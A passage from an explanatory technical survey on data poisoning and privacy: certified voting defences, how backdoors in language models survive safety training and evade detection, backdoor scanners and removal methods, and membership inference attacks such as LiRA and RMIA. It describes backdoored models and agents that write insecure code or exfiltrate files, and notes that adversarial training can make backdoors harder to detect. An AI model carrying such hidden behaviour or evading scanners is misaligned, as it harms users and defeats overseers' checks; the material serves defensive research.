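guaranteed insertions = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *b*) / 2, rounded down

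where *b* is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner. Here, the formula gives 119 or 120. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different slice. The same vote therefore guarantees protection against only 59 or 60 alterations, again depending on the tie-breaking rule.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data. The defender has to assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can change, but needs no knowledge of the poison itself.

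The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from very little data. The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images) and small photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions the method could withstand on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
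|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on an average of 20 images each can still vote well. Photographs are harder, and with 1,000 models the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then train on all the images and only the labels have to be divided. With this version, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

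Later work has improved the method but not removed the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit.

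Pretraining a large language model this way would be impractical. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. Dividing those among 1,000 models leaves 260 million tokens each, enough for a model with 13 million parameters. Training 1,000 full-size models on separate data would take 260 trillion tokens and 1,000 times the computing power. All 1,000 would have to vote on every token of an answer, and since the guarantee applies to each vote separately, changing the outcome of one vote could change the rest of the answer. The number of poisoned documents the guarantee covers can never exceed half the number of models, so protection against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, all in agreement.

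### What safety training does to a backdoor

Post-training may not remove the effects of poisoning. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, tested this on models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat a hostile phrase, and the other made it write code with security flaws. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) adds that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

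The linear model shows why clean training can fail to remove a backdoor. Clean examples never change the trigger's weight *v*, so it stays at −1.93 however long training continues. Training on an example with the trigger and the correct label raises *v*. At *x* = 8, the poisoned model's score is −1 and the correct target is +1, so the gradient is 2(−1 − 1) = −4, and the update increases the weight. Large networks reuse parameters for many purposes, so clean training may weaken a backdoor by accident, but developers can't rely on this. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors*, for example, survived three stages of clean post-training.

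### Scanning a model for a backdoor

People who download an open-weight model usually can't see its training data or tell what would trigger a backdoor in it. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that checks such models for backdoors. It needs the model's files, but not extra training, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and the scanner relies on this. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. The models often produced poisoned training examples, and on average 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor. The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur across the outputs.

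It ranks these pieces by placing each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measuring three effects:

- Attention: how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model tends to process a trigger almost in isolation, so low attention is suspicious.
- Output entropy: how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the model nearly certain.
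- Divergence: how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The candidate's score is a weighted sum of the three. The scanner tests the ten highest-scoring candidates by comparing the model's answers with and without them. For example, if a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to two dozen unrelated questions, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The search is easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

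Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 (88%) that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83% of the fixed-response backdoors. Two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42%, even though ICLScan had to be given the target behaviour.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still get the same result on a sample that small about one time in 20. The 41 fixed-response models also weren't very varied, since they came from a handful of base models and shared one trigger and one response.

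The poison in this experiment was also unusually concentrated. The researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response models they trained themselves, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise those examples. The tests don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor that came from a few hundred documents among billions of tokens of pretraining data.

The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing the attacker's target behaviour, but its final test needs a way to recognise that behaviour. The researchers used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code, with different ranking weights for each. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

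A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, with no fixed wording to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on such a backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

One detection method compares the suspect model with a reference model that is assumed to be clean. The reference is trained to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns how the suspect normally works, but not the hidden behaviour, because these prompts don't trigger it. The two models then differ most on prompts related to the trigger. A human auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences and looks for a common theme.

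Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. On eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, the kind that Microsoft's scanner handles best, so the two methods complement each other. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor whose prompts were not close to the trigger would see less evidence of the backdoor.

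A trigger can be hard to find even when the bad behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

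A defender who knows the trigger can compare the model's internal activity with and without it. Kim and colleagues average the activity in each case and take the difference to get a "backdoor direction". They then edit the weights so that the layers no longer add anything in that direction.

A cruder version of this edit also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusal. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 4), the backdoor direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The output's refusal component is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Deleting the backdoor component leaves (0, 4), whose refusal component is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The NEEDLE method makes the smallest change that removes the backdoor component and preserves the refusal component. Here, it gives (0, 6.25), whose refusal component is 0.8 × 6.25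 = 5. In practice, it preserves four refusal directions and corrects small errors layer by layer.

The researchers compared NEEDLE with other methods on two models with 4 billion parameters. The table shows the average attack success rate across six backdoors.

| Defence | Requires the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
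| CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between layers | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses components that test backdoors use | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors and barely affected others, so its results had standard deviations above 40 percentage points. CROW did well on Gemma but reduced the model's measured capability by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. NEEDLE reduced capability by less than 1% on average. It was weakest against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, because the behaviour to be removed was itself a refusal. Up to 15.5% of those attacks still worked.

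Deleting an internal feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's language and found that the features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the response.

NEEDLE doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model, but someone has to find the trigger first. A defender could look for it with a scanner such as Microsoft's, but any backdoor the scanner missed would stay in the model.

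### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Huang and colleagues tested a defense on an agent with 8 billion parameters. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in the model and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that this also disrupts the unknown one. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger instead set off the second backdoor's action.

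The unlearning step removed most of the surviving backdoors. When the researchers trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. In models with two to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of the existing ones, but unlearning the new one brought the success rate below 5% for 19 of 21.

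These results are much better than those Kim and colleagues got from clean fine-tuning, though the models and backdoors were different. The model's middle layers still showed signs of recognising the old trigger, and the study doesn't establish whether later training could revive the attack. A real defender also wouldn't have the original trigger, which is needed to measure the success rate, so they would have to trust that the procedure had worked.

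For smaller models, OWASP describes a method called selective amnesia. The developer trains the model on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its task and any backdoor, then teaches it the task again. This can require as little as 0.1% of the original training data, and on handwritten digits it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. The method is less suited to large language models, which have far more to relearn.

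Developers can also limit what a model can do, without knowing the trigger or even whether a backdoor exists. A backdoored coding agent can't send files to an attacker if its machine blocks outside connections. These limits do little against a backdoor that works through the agent's permitted output, for example by adding a subtle flaw to the code it was asked to write.

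## How can someone tell whether a record was in the training data?

Membership inference is the simplest recovery attack. The attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Researchers first used the idea on published genetic statistics to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled sample.

An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something private by finding out that it was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, to help doctors choose a drug dose. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in that data also learns that the patient has the disease, as Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The attacker could be an insurer who has the patient's general health record but doesn't know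 the diagnosis.

Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. A model may show that a visible trait often goes with a genetic risk, and that link applies to everyone with the trait, including people whose data the developer never had. Membership inference measures only the extra risk people take by letting a developer use their records.

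### A choice between two hypotheses

Researchers define the problem as a game. A developer trains a model on records drawn at random from some population, then flips a coin. On heads, the developer picks a record from the training data, and on tails, a new record from the same population. The attacker receives the record, can query the model, and has to guess whether the record came from the training data. Both records come from the same population so that the attacker can't tell from the record alone.

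In the averaging example, an attacker who knew the other three numbers could be certain whether the 10 was included. With a neural network, the attacker rarely knows the other records, and training involves chance, such as the order of the examples. Each hypothesis therefore predicts a range of possible models, and the two ranges overlap. The attacker can compare them with a likelihood ratio:

Λ = probability of the observed model if the record was in ÷ probability of the observed model if it was out

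The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test flags a record as a member when the likelihood ratio Λ exceeds some threshold. It is best in the sense that no other test with the same false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) has a higher true positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged). Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole set of network weights, so attackers estimate the ratio from the model's output on the record instead. Attacks differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

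### A threshold on the loss

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so a low loss on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed attacks that rely on this difference in loss. It measured their success by the attacker's "advantage", which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and is zero for random guessing.

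One simple attack on a classifier guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right on 100% of its training data and 80% of new data, the attack flags every training record and 80% of other records. The difference between those two rates, called the attack's advantage, is 20 percentage points. In general, the advantage equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. A large gap is the standard sign of overfitting, meaning the model has learned details of its training examples that don't carry over to other data.

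A finer version uses the size of the loss. The attacker queries the model once and guesses that the record was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold based on the model's average training loss, which developers often publish.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues had already taken a more elaborate approach, which doesn't require the attacker to choose a threshold by hand. The attacker trains several models, called shadow models or reference models, to imitate the target, using data similar to the target's. The attacker chose this data and so knows which records each shadow model learned from. The attacker runs members and non-members through the shadow models, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains another model to tell them apart. This attack model then classifies the target's output on the record in question.

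The attacker also needs data to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues tried altered copies of real records, records generated from general statistics about the population, and records found by querying the target model. In the last method, the attacker starts with a random record and keeps changing it until the target classifies it with high confidence.

The researchers tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Half of the test records were in the training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. Even when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data, the median was 90% against Google's model. The researchers also used Google's service to train a model on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict each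 patient's main procedure. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack flagged were in the training data.

Many of the target models were badly overfitted, and one image classifier was right on only 20% of new images. Yeom and colleagues later found that their single-query attack did almost as well as shadow models in similar tests. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the images they flagged had been in the training data, compared with 72–74% for Shokri and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the figures were 87% and over 99%. On handwritten digits, both attacks were barely better than guessing.

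### Why average accuracy misleads

The usual measure of an attack's success was long its accuracy on an even mix of records that were in the training data and records that weren't. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is the wrong measure. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is a real threat to anyone.

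The loss attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new images correctly, and the attack's average accuracy was 60%. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be training images, only 48% were. A low loss may just mean that an image is easy to classify. The attack was much better at ruling images out, since none of the 1% with the highest loss were in the training data.

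Outside the laboratory, non-members usually far outnumber members, so false positives make up a larger share of the records an attack flags. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are members, using an attack with a 10% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. The attack correctly flags 100 members but also wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 non-members, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the same attack would make 100 correct flags and only ten wrong ones.

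| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | About 1 | 99% |

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

### LiRA: a separate test for each record

The loss attack applies one threshold to all records, although some are much easier than others. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed, estimates what the model's output on each record would look like with and without that record in the training data. It works as follows:

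1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half don't.
2. Take the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, φ(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), using the natural logarithm. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while these scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
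3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the "in" models and for the "out" models.
4. Query the target model, convert its probability to a score in the same way, and compare the heights of the two bell curves at that score.

The last step gives the likelihood ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of a normal curve with the given mean μ and variance σ².

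Suppose one record's scores have a mean of 4 when it is in the training data and 2 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, so the score is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The "in" curve has a height of 0.397 at this point and the "out" curve 0.067, so this score is about 5.9 times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't.

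That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only one record in 100 is a member, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 5.9 gives a membership probability of under 6%. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, the attacker would need a threshold score of 5.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.994. About 14% of members would reach that threshold, but this record does not.

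The same output can mean something different for another record. Suppose the second record is so easy that its scores average 4 on models that didn't train on it and 4.2 on models that did. A score of 3.89 then gives a ratio of about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA and earlier attacks under the same conditions. The last two columns of the table give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

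| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained attack model | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Attack on outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The outlier attack had the lowest average accuracy of the four, yet it found more members than the two attacks above it. LiRA's advantage came from several additions. On CIFAR-10, giving each image its own threshold raised the true positive rate from zero to 1.7%. Converting the probabilities to scores and fitting normal curves then raised it to 5.6%, and adding queries on mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

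The main drawback is the computing time. These results took 256 shadow models at six minutes each, or about 26 hours, for small images, and a large model would take far longer. The attacker can use one set of shadow models to test many records, provided they have those records before training the shadow models. Otherwise, they can use an "offline" version that trains only "out" models in advance and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. In the example, 2.9% of non-members would score 3.89 or more.

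The attacker doesn't need any of the target's own training data. LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models were trained on entirely separate images of the same kind, but did worse when the images came from a different source.

### Cheaper tests that use other records

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, wanted a test that would work with only a few reference models. Their method, RMIA, compares the record *x* with many other records *z* from the same population. For each pair, it calculates

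LR(*x*, *z*) = [Pr(*x* | θ) / Pr(*x*)] ÷ [Pr(*z* | θ) / Pr(*z*)]

Pr(*x* | θ) is the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label of *x*, and Pr(*x*) is the average of that probability across the reference models. The score of *x* is the share of other records *z* for which LR(*x*, *z*) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more.

For example, suppose the target gives *x* a probability of 0.98 and the reference models average 0.70, a ratio of 1.4. Suppose also that the ratios for four other records are 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. If γ is 1, *x* scores 0.75 because its ratio is higher than three of the four. Comparing *x* with other records shows whether a ratio of 1.4 is unusual for this target, which might give higher probabilities than the reference models to all records.

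With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA identified 1.2% of training records at a false positive rate of 0.01%, while offline LiRA identified 0.5%. With 254 reference models, RMIA identified 4.3% and the stronger online form of LiRA identified 3.4%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also got much weaker results from offline LiRA than its inventors had reported, even though they used the inventors' code. Their conclusion that RMIA is always better is disputed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites later work in which LiRA found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA when the attacker had enough shadow models.

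RMIA counts wins and ignores their size. In the example, a record with a factor of 1.2 would also beat three of the four others and score 0.75. InfoRMIA, which Tao and Shokri (2026) proposed in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, uses the size of the difference instead:

score(*x*) = log[Pr(*x* | θ) / Pr(*x*)] − weighted average over *z* of log[Pr(*z* | θ) / Pr(*z*)]

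If the four other records count equally, their average logarithm is 0.11. Subtracting this average from the logarithm of each record's factor gives a score of about 0.22 for the record with a factor of 1.4 and about 0.07 for the one with 1.2. The two no longer tie, which matters most at low false positive rates, where the attacker must pick out the few strongest candidates. When the attacker ranks records against a single model, the average is the same for every *x*, so the ranking doesn't depend on how many other records the attacker has.

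Tao and Shokri compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with four reference models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, InfoRMIA found 5.8% of members, LiRA 0.12% and RMIA none, although InfoRMIA and RMIA were almost equal on a measure that averages over all thresholds. The older methods can perform better than they did here. The testing software didn't use mirrored or shifted copies of the images, and RMIA had found 2.9% of members in its original tests, which also used four reference models and had an even lower false positive rate.

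Models that have trained on a record tend to agree more closely about it. LiRA detects this sign, but RMIA and InfoRMIA don't use it. If the "in" scores in the LiRA example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the same score of 3.89 would favour membership by about 11.6 to 1. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) present PL-MIA, which combines LiRA's ratio with RMIA's comparisons and keeps the strength of each comparison. They report that, when false positives are rare, its true positive rate is more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks.

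### Which records are easiest to detect

Overfitting makes a model's training records easier to detect, but the gap between training and test accuracy is a poor measure of how much easier. Carlini and colleagues found one model that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap. Overfitting can show in the loss even when it doesn't show in accuracy, because a model may classify both training images and new images correctly while being far more confident about the training images.

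Jebreel and Sánchez demonstrated this by training CIFAR-10 models in three ways. The first followed the original LiRA experiments. The second added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the images during training. The third also started from a network already trained on a larger image collection.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Members LiRA found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
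|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same measures, with a pretrained network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

These figures still overstate how well a real attacker would do, because the researchers set the threshold using the target model's own scores on known members and non-members. A real attacker would have to set it using shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate for the second kind of model averaged 0.033%. If 1% of the records were members, an average of 67% of the records flagged on those models would be members, compared with 95% for the original models and 49% for the third kind.

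A model can also reveal which records it was trained on without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues showed that a malicious training program could hide a membership list in a network's responses to special inputs while barely reducing the accuracy of its ordinary predictions. An attacker who knew how to generate those inputs could check whether any record was in the training data.

Repetition should make a record easier to detect, because each copy adds to the training loss and so pushes the model to fit the record more closely. Similarly, removing the 10 from the list 4, 6, 8 and 10 lowers the average by 1, from 7 to 6. If the 10 appears twice, the average is 7.6, and removing both copies lowers it by 1.6.

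Rare and mislabelled records stand out because the model can't learn the right answer for them from other examples. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images at a time to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and measured how far apart the "in" and "out" scores were:

*d* = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

In the LiRA example, *d* is (4 − 2) / (1 + 1) = 1. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, *d* was close to 0. It was somewhat higher for correctly labelled images from another collection, and higher still for randomly labelled images of things that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images with random labels had the highest values. A model that wasn't trained on a particular picture of a cat labelled "truck" will give that label almost no probability, so a model that gives it a high probability was probably trained on the mislabelled picture.

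A record's vulnerability can vary between training runs. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the same experiment 12 times, changing only the random starting point. At the strictest threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 of them in all 12. The ranking of images from most to least vulnerable was more stable. A developer who wants to find the records most at risk should therefore use the ranking or combine several runs, instead of relying on the records flagged in a single run.

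### When the model returns only a label

Methods that use a loss or a probability fail if the model returns only its final answer, such as "dog". The attacker can still guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model's answer is correct, but then the false positive rate equals the model's accuracy on new data.

A better substitute for confidence is the distance to the decision boundary, which is how much the attacker has to change an input before its label changes. In the earlier classifier with a boundary at 5, an input of 8 is 3 away from the boundary and an input of 5.5 is only 0.5 away. For an image, the attacker can estimate the distance by adding increasing amounts of random noise until the label changes, or by searching for the smallest change that changes the label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) flags a record as a member if the estimated distance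 exceeds a threshold. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that members tend to be farther from the boundary and that label-only attacks sometimes beat earlier attacks that used confidence scores.

Later papers report weaker results for these attacks. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) argues that tests with equal numbers of members and non-members overestimated the attacks' success, especially against overfitted models. It finds that most of the attacks fail to separate the two groups because their distances from the decision boundary are too similar. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot alternative, reports that earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and have difficulty finding many members at low false positive rates. Hiding the confidence scores therefore makes it harder to identify individual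 members with certainty, but training still leaves traces in the model's answers.

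## Can membership tests show what a large language model was trained on?

LiRA, which compares a model's output on a record with the outputs of shadow models, worked best against image classifiers trained with many passes over a few tens of thousands of pictures. Writers and publishers want to know whether a particular article or book was in a chatbot's training data. In principle, the loss test is easy to apply to language models, because anyone who can see the probability a model gives to each token can calculate its loss on a passage. In pretrained language models, however, membership affects the loss only slightly, and researchers have disagreed about whether their tests detect it at all.

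### Why pretraining leaves a faint trace

Text is plentiful, so developers usually pretrain for only about one pass, or epoch, over the data. Each passage then affects only one training step among many thousands. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that membership tests improved steadily with each extra epoch that models trained on web text. Within a single training run, the tests got better over the first few thousand steps and then gradually worse as the model trained on more text.

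Members and non-members are also hard to tell apart because people quote, copy and reuse stock phrases. Duan and colleagues studied documents that the makers of the Pile had held out for testing. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. For computer code from GitHub, the figure was 76.9%. A model can therefore have a low loss on a document it never trained on.

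A membership test can also fail to flag text that is nearly identical to a training document. When the researchers replaced one random token in each of a set of training documents, the loss test flagged none of the altered versions, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members. An altered document is technically a non-member, but it still contains nearly everything in the original.

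Shadow models would help to separate text the model trained on from text that is merely easy to predict, but pretraining a large model costs more than most research groups can afford. A tester can instead use an existing model as a reference and subtract its loss on a passage from the target's. The reference should have trained on similar text but not on the passage itself, which is hard to arrange because developers collect much of the same text from the web. If both models trained on the passage, the subtraction removes the evidence that the target did. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models, and most worked poorly.

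### High scores from flawed benchmarks

Many early tests used no reference models. Min-K% Prob, from 2023, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens in a passage, on the theory that text outside the training data will contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities. Another test divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, so that repetitive writing isn't mistaken for memorised writing.

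To measure how well a test works, researchers need passages they know were in the training data and others they know were not. WikiMIA, a benchmark introduced with Min-K% Prob, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The best published test on WikiMIA identified 43.2% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.839.

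AUC, the "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose two members score 5 and 3, and two non-members score 4 and 1. The member has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because AUC combines performance across all thresholds into one number, it doesn't show how a test performs when false positives have to be rare.

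Duan and colleagues got much lower scores when members and non-members came from the same collection. They ran five tests against Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the AUC over the whole Pile ranged from 0.511 to 0.558. No test exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except GitHub code, where the highest score against any of the models was 0.717. The researchers then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with articles from August 2023 or later, more than three years newer than the training text. The best test's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796 against the same model.

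Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well a program could do on such benchmarks without using the model at all. On WikiMIA, a program that looked only for dates in the text found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, which already beat the best published test. A program that counted words found 94.7%. The same approach worked on all eight benchmarks they tried:

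| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Program that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (older and newer books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv (scientific papers) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
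| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The programs were simple. For the first of the one-month arXiv benchmarks, the program guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even a gap of one month left differences in vocabulary. Papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term linked to a conference deadline in March.

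Some of the margins in the table are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to recreate the benchmarks that weren't public. But even a tie discredits a benchmark, because it shows that a test could get the same score without detecting any trace of training. The published tests may still have detected such traces, but these benchmarks can't show whether they did.

A fair benchmark needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model has trained on them. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from the training runs of five Pythia models. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the text a model sees before a given step is of the same kind as the text it sees afterwards. They took copies of the models saved near the end of the first pass over the data, and used text from earlier steps as members and text from later steps as non-members. Programs that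 ignored the model now failed, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published tests did hardly any better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

This experiment could have missed a weak effect. The standard error of each AUC was about 0.013, so a test with a true AUC of 0.52 would usually have looked like guessing. None of the six tests used a separate reference model, although the reference-based test was the best overall in Duan and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released. The benchmark removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data but doesn't filter members the same way, so the remaining non-members are unusually distinctive. This flaw should make tests look better than they are, so it can't explain the low scores.

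### LiRA on language models

The near-chance results could mean that pretrained models leak very little about individual passages, or that the tests were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to find out which by training shadow models. They pretrained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples of C4, a large collection of web text. Each shadow model for the largest size was trained on over 20 billion tokens. The largest experiment used over 50 million training passages, whereas earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

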